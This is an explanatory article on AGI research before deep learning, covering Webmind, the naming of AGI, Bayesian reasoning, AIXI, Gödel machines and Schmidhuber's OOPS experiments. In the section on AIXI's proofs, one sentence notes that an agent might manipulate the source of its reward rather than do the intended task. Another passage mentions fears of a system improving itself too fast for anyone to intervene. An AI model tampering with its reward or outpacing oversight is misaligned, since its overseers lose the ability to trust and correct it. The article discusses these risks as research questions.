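# Engineering artificial general intelligence before deep learning: probabilistic and heuristic methods

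## What was artificial general intelligence research in the 2000s, and what divided it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to solve many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Building such a machine was the original aim of artificial intelligence (AI) research in the 1950s, but by 2000 few AI researchers still worked on it. Most wrote programs for a single task, such as playing chess, diagnosing an illness or proving theorems. Those who still wanted a general machine called this "narrow AI". They were a scattered group of academics, company founders and independent programmers. During the 2000s they adopted the name AGI, published a book, and started a conference and a journal, but they did not agree on a method. Some started from a mathematical ideal of a rational agent, defined using probability, and looked for ways to approximate it. Others built systems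 from rules, search methods and models of human psychology, then ran them to see what worked.

### The turn to narrow tasks

Two failures did much to discredit projects aimed at general intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s, solved puzzles and little else. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large state-backed effort of the 1980s, missed its goals. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 collection on AGI theory, write that most of the field reacted by growing wary of grand ambitions and turning to specific problems and single mental functions. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide that he still updates, dates this shift to the 1970s and 1980s.

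There were reasonable arguments for the change. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, praised the field for building on existing theories, backing claims with theorems or rigorous experiments, and tackling real applications instead of toy examples. Researchers could also measure a chess program by its wins and losses, but they had no comparable measure for a partly built general intelligence.

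Wang and Goertzel acknowledged the practical gains but complained that the field had split into fragments that nobody knew how to join into one coherent system. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel argued that this was because the best way to build one faculty of mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a whole mind. They based this claim on experience, and it was hard to check because no one had built a general machine, from narrow parts or in any other way.

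Holding the minority view hurt a researcher's reputation. The mathematician Ben Goertzel told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that if you talked in the 1990s about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

### Webmind and the naming of AGI

Goertzel had already tried to build one commercially. In early 1998 he and five co-founders obtained seed money for a New York company, later named Webmind Inc., that aimed to create and sell the first truly intelligent program. This history comes mainly from Goertzel's *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), which he wrote a week after the company closed. A co-founder's family supplied the first funds, enough for a few months. Wealthy readers then sent cheques after a *Wall Street Journal* column, a friend made a loan, and in 1999 a small Chicago venture firm and a retired derivatives trader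 invested larger sums. At one point the company employed 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil.

The design treated a mind as many small software agents that find patterns in one another. One group of agents, loosely modelled on neural networks, found associations between ideas. Those associations guided a reasoning module. Another module generated new concepts by simulated evolution, and the reasoning module evaluated them. Much of the reasoning module came from Pei Wang, the firm's first paid employee, who had brought his own half-finished reasoning system.

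At the start of 2001 all the modules ran together for the first time, revealing two faults. The system had hundreds of adjustable numbers that affected one another, so it was very hard to tune, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it. Each fault made the other worse, because finding good settings takes many trial runs and every run was slow. Webmind had meanwhile tried to earn money from simpler products, a stock-market predictor and a text classifier, but the predictor proved nearly impossible to sell. The company shut on 2 April 2001. Goertzel still judged his thinking machine three-quarters finished, but this is a founder's estimate of a system that never reached the teaching stage. The episode shows that, for a design with many interacting parts, the difficulty lay in running the parts together rather than in building them.

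The name dates from around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who had led research and development at Webmind, were editing a book on machines with broad abilities under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked friends for something less provocative. Shane Legg, a former Webmind employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the same phrase in a 1997 article, but Goertzel learned of it only years later. The existing alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" also recalled the g factor, the general ability that psychologists hope to measure with IQ tests.

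In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that this body of work had kept a very low profile and had lacked a name until then. Most of the book's chapters dated from 2002 and 2003. Goertzel remembers it being published in 2005, Wang gives 2006, and the usual citation is 2007.

### A small community and its money

In May 2006 Goertzel and Bruce Klein, the president of his next company, held a workshop on AGI that drew about 40 researchers, by Wang's count. In a talk, Goertzel (2007) described a mix of academic and industry researchers and outspoken futurists. The first group included Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams of IBM, who led a project there to simulate a mind. The futurists included Hugo de Garis, who wanted to evolve artificial brains in hardware, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that began in 2000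 with the aim of speeding up the development of AI and had since turned to how to make it safe. Goertzel thought the gap between the two groups was surprisingly small, since many of the academics cared more about general intelligence than they liked to admit at work.

He guessed that at least 50 of 2,000 people at an AI conference would want to discuss human-level general intelligence. Even this was an increase, since he could recall no workshops or special sessions on the subject at mainstream conferences five years before. Mainstream researchers were also showing some interest, and *AI Magazine* published a special issue on human-level intelligence. AGI researchers nevertheless started their own conference series in 2008, a journal in 2009, and a society. Wang attributes this to the mainstream's continuing indifference to their view. He also records that the workshop's participants agreed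 that intelligence should be studied as a whole, but disagreed about what AGI was and how to reach it.

Money was scarce, and much of it came from private donors and investors. After Webmind closed, the Real AI Institute (2001) asked the public for $500,000 to cover a year's living expenses for a core team that included Goertzel and Wang, and promised a "baby digital mind" by March 2002. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, a June 2001 message to a futurist mailing list, Goertzel sought investments of between $1,000 and $1 million for a successor firm and remarked that investors, once generous, had become conservative. Wikipedia's article *Ben Goertzel* lists a $100,000 grant for AGI research in 2001 from the foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Goertzel and Pennachin later ran two companies, Biomind and Novamente, according to the publisher's page for their book *Artificial General Intelligence*.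 Novamente was also the name of their new AGI design.

The Singularity Institute, a small organisation, also became a funder. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel wrote that the Singularity Institute and his own company had together paid for the start of OpenCog in 2008. OpenCog was an open-source AGI project that began with code from Novamente. Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute during this period, but OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The tie weakened after a change of leadership, and the institute later decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. For a short time, the institute had helped pay for a system that its builders meant to improve by trial, while people close to the institute were coming to believe that nobody should build an AGI without first proving it safe.

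The community's vocabulary is now used much more widely than its designs. In September 2026, executives at Nvidia and OpenAI announced that AGI had arrived, or nearly arrived, with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, but neither defined the term. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared the model's results with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence.

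### Bayes' theorem, search and reward

The disagreements about design turn on a few technical ideas. The most important is Bayes' theorem, a rule for changing the probability of a hypothesis when evidence comes in. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone sees the evidence. P(E given H) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how probable the evidence is overall.

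Suppose a program monitors a pump that has a fault in 20 of 1,000 hours, so the prior probability of a fault in any given hour is 2 percent. An alarm sounds in 90 percent of the faulty hours and 5 percent of the healthy ones, which gives 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a fault is therefore 18 out of 67, or about 27 percent. Most people guess far higher because they focus on the 90 percent and forget how rare faults are. If a second alarm of the same quality also sounds, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the program uses 27 percent as its new prior and calculates an 87 percent probability of a fault.

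To choose an action, the program also needs to know the value of each outcome. Suppose stopping the pump costs $100 and running it with a fault costs $1,000. Before any alarm, the chance of a fault is 2 percent, so the expected cost of running the pump is $20 and the program should let it run. After one alarm, the expected cost rises to about $269, so the program should stop the pump, even though there is probably no fault. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A fully probabilistic agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

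The arithmetic is easy for one pump but quickly becomes unmanageable as facts are added. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and in principle each combination needs its own probability. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, from the 1980s, reduce the number of probabilities needed by recording only which facts depend directly on which others. Pennachin and Goertzel accepted that such networks had succeeded in many narrow domains, but argued that a network needs a reasonably accurate model of its domain and that learning the model from data is very difficult. A general machine would have to learn such models constantly.

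A heuristic is a method that usually works but is not guaranteed to. Heuristics matter most in search, where a program looks for a sequence of steps that leads from a starting position to a goal. The General Problem Solver, for example, used one on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with one spare peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks allow 59,049 arrangements, and the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves. The General Problem Solver broke the goal into subgoals instead of examining every arrangement. To move the largest disk, it first had to shift the nine smaller ones to the spare peg, and to do that it first had to shift eight, and so on, until it could choose the next move by a simple rule. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that any mind would probably need something like this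 for planning. They also pointed out that the program learned nothing from its successes and was too rigid to solve more than a few kinds of puzzle.

Reinforcement learning means learning to act from a numerical reward received after actions. In the simplest version, the program keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings. If the estimate is 0.5 and the action then brings a reward of 1, the program moves the estimate part of the way, perhaps to 0.55. It must sometimes try actions that look worse, or it may never find a better one. The reward often comes long after the action that produced it, so the program has to work out which of many earlier steps led to it. Both camps could use the method, since a theorist can define an ideal agent as one that collects the most reward, and an engineer can install a reward learner as one component among several.

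### Eight families of design

Pennachin and Goertzel's chapter, which opens the 2007 volume, sorts AI work into eight categories by technique. The oldest is symbolic AI, which stores knowledge as explicit statements or rules. It had produced most of the ambitious projects, including the General Problem Solver, the hand-typed store of common sense called Cyc, and Soar, Newell's attempt at a unified theory of human thought. A second category, which includes Bayesian networks and Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), adds a treatment of uncertainty to the symbols. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, had led to fewer direct attempts at general intelligence.

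Evolutionary methods, which breed programs by variation and selection, served mostly as parts of other systems. Artificial life, the simulation of whole creatures in the hope that intelligence will evolve in them, had yielded interesting miniature organisms but remained, in the survey's words, "a dream and a vision". The survey also lists embedded systems but gives no example. Program search looks through possible programs for one that solves the problem at hand. Its theorists first defined methods that provably achieve general intelligence but cannot run in practice, then looked for weaker versions that can. The last category, integrative systems, combines elements of the others. Pennachin and Goertzel warned that combining modules from different schools does not work, and that most of the borrowed ideas have to be half reinvented inside a common framework. Their warning fits what had happened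 at Webmind.

They had a stake in the integrative approach, which they gave an "excellent chance" of success, because their own design, Novamente, was integrative. But they added that researchers' hunches about their own projects are unreliable, and that many of the book's contributors had to be wrong about something important because their designs contradicted one another.

### Three separate questions

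Two people can use the same technique for opposite reasons, so a list of techniques does not show what the contributors disagreed about. Describing the dispute as probability against heuristics conflates three questions that can be answered independently.

One question that divided researchers was how a system should represent uncertainty. It can attach a probability to every belief and update it by Bayes' theorem. It can use another measure, as NARS does by tracking how much evidence a belief rests on. Or it can use rules that hold well enough, without numbers. Researchers disagreed about whether probability is the only coherent way to reason under uncertainty, and whether a machine with limited time and memory can do the calculations.

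Projects also differed in where their designs came from. An engineer can define perfect behaviour and derive a practical system that approximates it, or can assemble mechanisms that already do something useful. Wang describes several strategies. A hybrid project builds separate functions and connects them afterwards, but they may prove incompatible. An integrated project fixes the overall architecture before designing the modules, and then has to divide up the mind correctly and coordinate the pieces. A unified project extends one core technique step by step, so its success depends on how far that technique can be extended.

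Researchers also disagreed about how to establish that an AGI system could be trusted. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases someone runs, a proof covers every case its assumptions allow. But Goertzel argued in his IEET essay that a theorem about a program applies to a physical machine only if the assumptions about that machine are right, and that proving the machine will pursue a goal is of little help if nobody can state the goal precisely. He preferred to build early systems and study them by experiment. By his account, people around the Singularity Institute feared that such a system might improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene.

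The systems of the period combined the answers freely. The table follows the descriptions by Pennachin and Goertzel and by Wang, with some simplification.

| System | How it represents uncertainty | Where the design comes from | Main ground for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent | Probability | Derived from an ideal | Proof; no computer can run it |
| OOPS, Jürgen Schmidhuber's program searcher | Probabilities that ration time among candidate programs | Derived from an ideal, then cut down | Proof, with some tests |
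| NARS | Amount of evidence | Derived from one theory of reasoning | Argument and tests |
| Novamente | Largely probability | Assembled from many methods | Tests |
| ACT-R, a model of human thought | Equations that estimate each rule's costs and benefits | Assembled from findings in psychology | Comparison with human subjects |
| Soar | Mostly rules and heuristics | Assembled around a theory of problem solving | Tests |
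| Cyc | Mostly logic | Assembled by hand, fact by fact | Practical use |

Whether to use probability and whether to derive a system from a single principle were separate questions, so researchers did not fall neatly into two camps. NARS is the clearest example, because Wang rejected probability but still derived the system from a single principle. He groups it with AIXI because of that derivation. Goertzel's Novamente used probability in its reasoning component, but the system as a whole was an assembly of parts that only testing could justify.

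### Neats and scruffies

AI had been through a similar quarrel before. In the mid-1970s Roger Schank, who worked on programs that process ordinary language, classed his colleagues as "neats" or "scruffies". The neats, of whom John McCarthy at Stanford was a leading example, wanted a single formal, mathematical method. The scruffies, including Schank, used whatever produced the right behaviour and adjusted it by hand. Marvin Minsky of MIT later made the best-known case for the scruffy view, arguing that intelligence comes from a vast diversity of mechanisms rather than a single principle. In 1983 Nils Nilsson, then president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, told its members that they needed both approaches.

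The old labels "neat" and "scruffy" match the second and third columns of answers fairly well, since neats derived and proved while scruffies assembled and tested. They are not a reliable guide to how researchers handled uncertainty. The neats of the 1970s worked mainly in logic, where a statement is true or false, and probability became the favoured formal language only later. By 2003, when Russell and Norvig wrote of a "victory of the neats", the winning methods were largely statistical, and researchers were applying them to narrow problems. Cyc fits neither label fully. Its knowledge is in formal logic, which neats favoured, but its builders typed it in one statement at a time, and historians of AI have usually counted the project as scruffy.

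## How would an ideal probabilistic agent think and act?

The purest "neat" design of the 2000s was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by Marcus Hutter of IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins by supposing that computing power is unlimited. A program could then play perfect chess by examining every possible game, but driving a car would still be hard, because nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver has to solve. Hutter offered AIXI as a precise statement of the whole problem of AI, in which an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment must collect as much reward as it can. The definition combines Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction with the rule of maximising expected utility.

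### Every program is a hypothesis

Bayes' theorem updates a prior but does not supply one. In the pump example, the prior came from a record of past faults, but a machine in an unfamiliar environment has no such record. Solomonoff solved this by treating every computer program as a hypothesis about how the data arise. A program ℓ bits long gets a prior of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the prior. The rule combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest one.

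The number 2^−ℓ is also the chance of writing a particular ℓ-bit program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Solomonoff defined the prior probability of a sequence of data as the chance that a computer running such a random program prints output that begins with that sequence. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so that the priors add up to no more than 1.

Suppose two programs are candidate explanations for a string of bits. The first is 10 bits long and treats the data as coin flips, so it gives each observed bit a probability of 1/2. The second is 20 bits long and predicts every bit exactly. Their priors are 2^−10 and 2^−20, which favours the first by 1,024 to 1. Each new bit halves the first program's weight, while the second keeps its full weight as long as its predictions are correct.

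| Bits seen so far | Weight of the 10-bit program against the 20-bit program | Combined probability that the 20-bit program's next prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 50.05% |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 75% |
| 11 | 1 to 2 | 83% |
| 20 | 1 to 1,024 | 99.95% |

The 20-bit program makes up for its extra 10 bits of length after 10 bits of data, but a single wrong prediction would reduce its weight to zero. Solomonoff induction does this calculation for all programs at once and predicts using the weighted average of their predictions.

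This method makes only a limited number of mistakes on data that a program generates exactly. If that program is 20 bits long, it starts with a weight of 2^−20 and keeps that weight, so the total weight of the remaining programs can never fall below 2^−20. The total starts at 1 or less. If the predictor always chooses the next bit with more weight behind it, each mistake cuts the total by at least half. The predictor therefore makes at most 20 mistakes, however long the data are.

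The length of the shortest program that generates some data is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, written K, so in general the limit is K mistakes. The value of K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. That amount makes little difference over a long run of data but can make a large difference early on, which later critics of AIXI used to dispute the claim that it is optimal.

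### The equation

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent affects what it will see next. At each step, AIXI takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r, which together make up a percept. A hypothesis is now a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, who built the first practical approximation to AIXI, put its whole rule for choosing actions in one line. With k for the current step and m for the last step that the agent takes into account, the rule is:

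action at step k = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over, and "argmax" means the action that gives the highest value. The final sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The sum over programs gives the weight of one possible sequence of actions and percepts up to step m. A program counts towards this weight only if it prints exactly those percepts when it receives those actions. The sequence includes everything that has already happened, so any program that contradicts the agent's experience is excluded. AIXI therefore needs no separate learning step. Dividing the weights by the total weight of the programs that fit the past would turn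 them into probabilities, but it would scale every action's value equally and leave the choice unchanged.

The square bracket contains the total reward in that future. To its left, "max" and Σ alternate because the agent controls its actions but not its percepts. The agent chooses the best option for each action and takes a weighted average over the percepts the environment might produce. The order matters because the agent will see each percept before it chooses its next action, so its plan can branch according to what happens.

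Suppose a machine has two levers, and only two programs, one 10 bits long and the other 12, fit its history so far. In both programs, the left lever always gives 1 point. The right lever always gives 0 points in the 10-bit program and 2 points in the 12-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the agent assigns a 20 percent chance to the right lever giving 2 points. If only one step remains, the right lever is worth 0.4 points on average, so the agent pulls the left one.

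If five steps remain, pulling the left lever every time earns 5 points. Trying the right lever first has a 20 percent chance of leading to 10 points and an 80 percent chance of leading to only 4, because the agent loses one turn before going back to the left lever. The average is 5.2 points, so the agent tries the right lever. Ordinary reinforcement learners need an extra rule to make them explore, but AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up by exploring.

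AIXI also uses its complete history, whereas many learning methods depend on situations recurring. Hutter had in mind agents that see through a camera and might never receive the same image twice. The programs in the equation are deterministic, but AIXI can handle an environment that involves chance. Veness and colleagues give an equivalent equation in which the hypotheses are probability distributions, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity.

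### How far ahead to look

The last step m sets the agent's horizon, and Hutter regarded it as the only significant arbitrary choice in the definition. An agent rewarded only for winning a chess game needs a horizon well beyond the length of a game, and it would play very badly if it maximised only the next reward.

An infinite horizon can lead to absurd behaviour. In one example, s days of work in a row earn s² days of holiday, and only the holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. An agent that expects to live forever can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so it never stops working and its total reward is zero.

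A designer can instead discount distant rewards by a fixed percentage per step, but that percentage is itself arbitrary. The horizon could also grow with the agent's age, and he remarked that people of age k rarely plan more than k years ahead. He was unsure whether the choice would be a minor detail, given a long enough horizon, or a central problem for any system that plans.

### What the proofs cover

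The proofs about AIXI assume that the environment follows some computable rule, which may involve chance. This is a weak assumption, since it covers almost any scientific model that a computer can simulate. The proofs also assume finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite horizon. Under these conditions, AIXI by definition has the highest expected reward of any agent under its own prior. It is harder to determine how well AIXI does in its actual environment.

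AIXI does learn to predict that environment. Veness and colleagues prove that its squared prediction errors, added up over all steps, have an expected total of at most K × ln 2, where K is now the complexity of the environment. For a 20-bit environment this is about 14, however long the agent runs, so the errors must shrink towards zero. But the bound applies only to the consequences of actions the agent takes. AIXI can remain permanently wrong about a lever it never pulls, and it may never pull the lever because of that wrong belief.

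Hutter also reports a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee is weak because an agent that beats all others in a single environment is Pareto optimal even if it fails everywhere else. Hutter describes the property as a necessary condition for optimality.

He showed that stronger guarantees are impossible. In one pair of environments, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. An agent cannot tell which environment it is in before it acts, so every agent fails badly in at least one of them.

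Another of his examples works like a combination lock. Only one action earns a reward, and the agent has to find it by trial and error. A 20-bit lock has 1,048,576 possible combinations, and for any fixed order of guessing there is one that the agent tries last, so it can make more than a million mistakes. A predictor makes at most 20 mistakes on a 20-bit sequence because each mistake eliminates half of the remaining weight, while a wrong guess at the lock may eliminate only one combination.

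Some results hold for narrower classes of environment. If some policy can approach the best possible average reward in every environment of a class without knowing which one it is in, then a Bayesian agent whose prior covers exactly that class can too. Such classes include repeated games and gambling machines with unknown odds. However, each class needs its own agent, so the result does not apply to AIXI, which is a single universal agent.

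Hutter therefore presented his main statement, that no program could learn or solve problems in significantly fewer steps than AIXI, as a claim and not a theorem, though he firmly believed it and gave arguments for it. He thought it unfair to blame an agent for a fatal choice made without information, and proposed counting such a choice as one mistake. He conjectured that, on this measure, AIXI's share of wrong decisions falls to zero in every environment relevant to AI. Veness, Hutter and colleagues later wrote that AIXI rapidly learns an accurate model and then acts optimally. The bound on prediction errors supports the claim about learning but not the claim about acting optimally, because it doesn't cover actions the agent never tries.

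All these results depend on a reward that the agent receives as a number from outside. An agent might find it easier to manipulate the source of this number than to do the intended task, a problem that became important in later work on AI safety.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

To calculate the sum over programs, a computer would have to determine which programs print the required percepts. Some programs run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no general method can distinguish all of these from programs that are just slow. A computer could run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add each program's weight when its output matched the percepts. The total would rise towards the correct value, but nobody could tell how far below it the total still was.

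Planning would also take a huge amount of computation, even if the agent had a fast and correct model of its environment, because it would have to examine every possible future. With 2 possible actions and 10 possible percepts per step, looking 10 steps ahead means considering 20^10 futures, about 10 trillion. This calculation would eventually finish, whereas AIXI's sum over programs is uncomputable.

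Hutter's response was AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only agent programs that are at most l bits long and that take at most t computing steps to choose an action. Each program must suggest an action and also state how much future reward it expects to earn. This invites exaggeration, since a program could win by promising enormous rewards. AIXItl therefore accepts only programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward, as measured by AIXI's prior. It works as follows:

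1. Before acting, generate every string of bits up to a chosen length and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits.
2. At each step, run every remaining program on the history so far. Stop any program that exceeds t computing steps and set its stated reward to zero.
3. Take the action suggested by the program with the highest stated reward, receive the next percept, and repeat from the second stage.

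There are about 2^l programs of the permitted length, so choosing each action takes up to about t × 2^l computing steps. If l is 100 bits (about 12 characters of text) and t is 1,000, choosing one action would take about 1.3 × 10^33 steps. A supercomputer performing 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 million years. Allowing programs long enough to be useful would require far more computation. At 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, the number of candidate programs has more than 2,400 digits.

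The preparation takes even more computation, about L² × 2^L steps for proofs of length L, and a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. AIXItl does this work only once, but it would take too long to be practical.

AIXItl's estimate of its own reward is guaranteed to be at least as high as that of any program within the limits on length and time, provided a short enough proof exists that the program never overestimates its reward. This guarantee leaves out some good agents. A program might choose excellent actions but have no quick way to justify them with a high estimate, or it might never overestimate its reward but need a very long proof to show this. Switching between programs can also disrupt a plan, much as a chess player may struggle to take over a stranger's game halfway through.

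Pennachin and Goertzel thought AIXItl would not be a good way to build an AGI, because of the overhead of trying every other program before finding the best one, but they considered the theory highly significant. They argued that if intelligence means maximising some function of a system's behaviour, then creating AGI is basically a matter of using time and memory efficiently. The inference is sound, but nearly all of the engineering work remains, because AIXItl achieves its generality by ignoring efficiency.

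### A machine that proves its own improvements

In AIXItl, the procedure for checking proofs and comparing programs never changes, so the system can never get rid of its enormous overhead. In *Gödel Machines*, Hutter's IDSIA colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a design that can revise any part of its own software. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how formal statements can refer to themselves.

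A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary method, such as a reinforcement learner. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting software, the resources that computation uses, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function that the machine must maximise. The axioms can describe the software they are part of because a program can contain a complete description of itself.

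The proof searcher generates possible new programs, each paired with a proof, until it finds a proof that switching to the new program now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software unchanged. The machine then runs that program, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It may also replace the utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one.

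Under this rule, a machine that leaves its software unchanged keeps searching, so the value of making no change includes the value of everything the search might find later. A proof that switching is better must therefore show that it is better than waiting, which keeps the machine from accepting a small improvement when waiting for a better one would be worth more. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. This optimality is relative to those axioms and to the original search method, so it does not guarantee good rewrites if the axioms describe the environment wrongly.

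Some improvements would be easy to prove. If a small change doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, and the machine will run for a long time, the change clearly saves more time than it takes. The machine would only need to establish which of the two expected utilities is larger, without calculating either. In another of his examples, the machine starts with AIXItl as its problem solver in an environment where pressing a lever always brings a reward. A short proof could show that it should abandon AIXItl's long preparation and start pressing the lever.

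Proofs about more interesting changes are much harder to find. A new learning method, for instance, may do well in some environments and badly in others, so a proof has to account for its effects over the rest of the machine's life, including its effects on all later rewrites. Some improvements cannot be proved to be improvements at all. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and the machine has to ignore an improvement if the statement that it is useful is one of these. Schmidhuber acknowledged that usually nobody knows in advance whether a given program can be provably improved.

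Even when a proof exists, a Gödel machine has to find it in time. Its initial searcher runs proof-generating programs and divides its time among them according to their prior probability. If that prior is 2^−ℓ, as in Solomonoff induction, a program of 100 bits gets about one part in 10^30 of the search time. AIXItl has the same kind of delay. A Gödel machine could in principle remove the delay by improving its searcher, but it must first find a proof using the slow initial one. Until then it behaves like the ordinary program it started with, but with less computing time because the search uses some of it.

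Schmidhuber replied that if no proof of an improvement exists, people cannot do much either. This is an unconvincing defence of the design, because programmers regularly adopt changes they have tested but could not prove to be improvements. His stronger argument was that testing is often too slow. An agent might have to spend its whole life measuring how a change affects lifetime reward, whereas checking a proof is quick.

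Schmidhuber had himself used testing in his earlier success-story algorithm, in which a learner modified its own code and later undid any change that had not led to faster reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because measuring past rewards does not guarantee the best change. But he reported that learners using the earlier method had already solved a complex task in which they could observe only part of their surroundings.

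## What running programs came out of the probabilistic ideal?

AIXItl would need millions of years to choose a single action, and a Gödel machine may take as long to find its first proof. But between 2002 and 2011, several groups wrote programs based on probability theory that produced answers in seconds or days. Two of them, Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) and a reduced version of AIXI called MC-AIXI, came directly from the theory of universal search and prediction. Two others, Numenta's hierarchical temporal memory and the programming language Church, came from a separate tradition of building Bayesian models of particular situations.

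### Sharing time among programs

OOPS extends a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. The method applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can check, and it needs a prior probability for every candidate program. It sets a time limit T and runs each program for a share of T equal to the program's probability. If no program solves the problem, it doubles T and starts again. A program with a prior of 1 in 1,000 that needs 500 steps gets enough time once T reaches 500,000. The earlier rounds together take only about as long as the last one.

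Levin's search takes at most a fixed multiple of the time the best program needs, however large the problem is. But the multiple grows as the best program's prior shrinks, so it can be enormous. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber remarked that multiples above 2^500 do not make sense within this universe.

He tried to shrink the multiple by letting the search learn from earlier problems. OOPS solves a series of problems in order and permanently stores, or "freezes," each successful program. On the next problem, it spends half its time on continuations of the latest successful program. It tests these only on the new problem, because the frozen part already solves the old ones. It spends the other half on new programs, which must solve every problem so far.

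A new program can call a frozen one, or copy it and edit the copy. It can also change the probabilities of the possible next instructions in its own code, because OOPS runs each program while still writing it, one instruction at a time. When a program makes an error or uses up its share of time, OOPS undoes the program's changes to memory and tries a different instruction.

Schmidhuber calculated that OOPS takes at most about eight times as long as a search that divides its time perfectly according to the same priors. Splitting the time in half, doubling the limit and undoing changes can each double the time taken. He expected a factor below about 100 once the overheads of real hardware were included. The guarantee is relative to the priors, so if they make the solution very improbable, even a search that divides its time perfectly will be slow.

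### Thirty disks

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. Solving the puzzle with thirty disks takes more than a billion moves, but a short recursive program, one that calls itself on smaller cases, can generate the moves for any number of disks. He gave OOPS 71 basic instructions, including one that moves a disk and two that swap the roles of the pegs. With these alone, OOPS running on a personal computer could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks in a week.

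He then added one instruction for writing a 1 and another for writing a 2, and trained OOPS on a series of 30 easier tasks before giving it the puzzle. In task n, a program had to write n 1s followed by n 2s, and also solve all the smaller cases. OOPS solved the first five tasks with clumsy code that it kept lengthening. At the sixth, after about 0.3 days, it found a short recursive program that works for any n. That program solved the remaining 24 tasks in about 20 milliseconds.

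OOPS next worked through the Hanoi puzzle from 1 disk to 30. About three days into the run, while working on the three-disk puzzle, it found a program that solves every case. The whole run of 60 tasks took about four days and tested roughly 94 billion program prefixes.

The training helped unexpectedly by letting the Hanoi program's first three instructions raise the probability of the instructions that the earlier program used, including those for defining and calling a procedure. The other seven instructions then build a procedure that calls itself twice, and none of the ten calls the earlier program. Schmidhuber estimated that raising these probabilities made the solution about 1,000 times quicker to find, reducing the search from several years to a few days.

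He reported that learning systems had solved the puzzle with only three to five disks, and that conventional planning programs tended to fail above 15. However, the planners searched for sequences of moves, which double in length with each added disk, whereas OOPS searched for a program to generate them.

Schmidhuber also did a lot of preparation by hand. He supplied the number of disks and a symbol for each peg, raised the probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful, and chose a training task with a recursive solution. He acknowledged all this, and calculated that with a better prior, one that kept only the seven instructions that matter, OOPS could solve ten disks in under an hour without any training. The experiment shows that a search through programs can reuse what it has learned, but also that the result depends heavily on the programmer's choice of prior.

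OOPS cannot invent its own practice problems, and a badly chosen series of problems may waste more time than it saves. It also has to undo failed attempts, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible for a physical robot. It does not learn a model of its surroundings. Schmidhuber sketched a reinforcement learner made from two OOPS modules, one searching for better predictions and the other for better plans, but he left open whether it would use its time nearly optimally.

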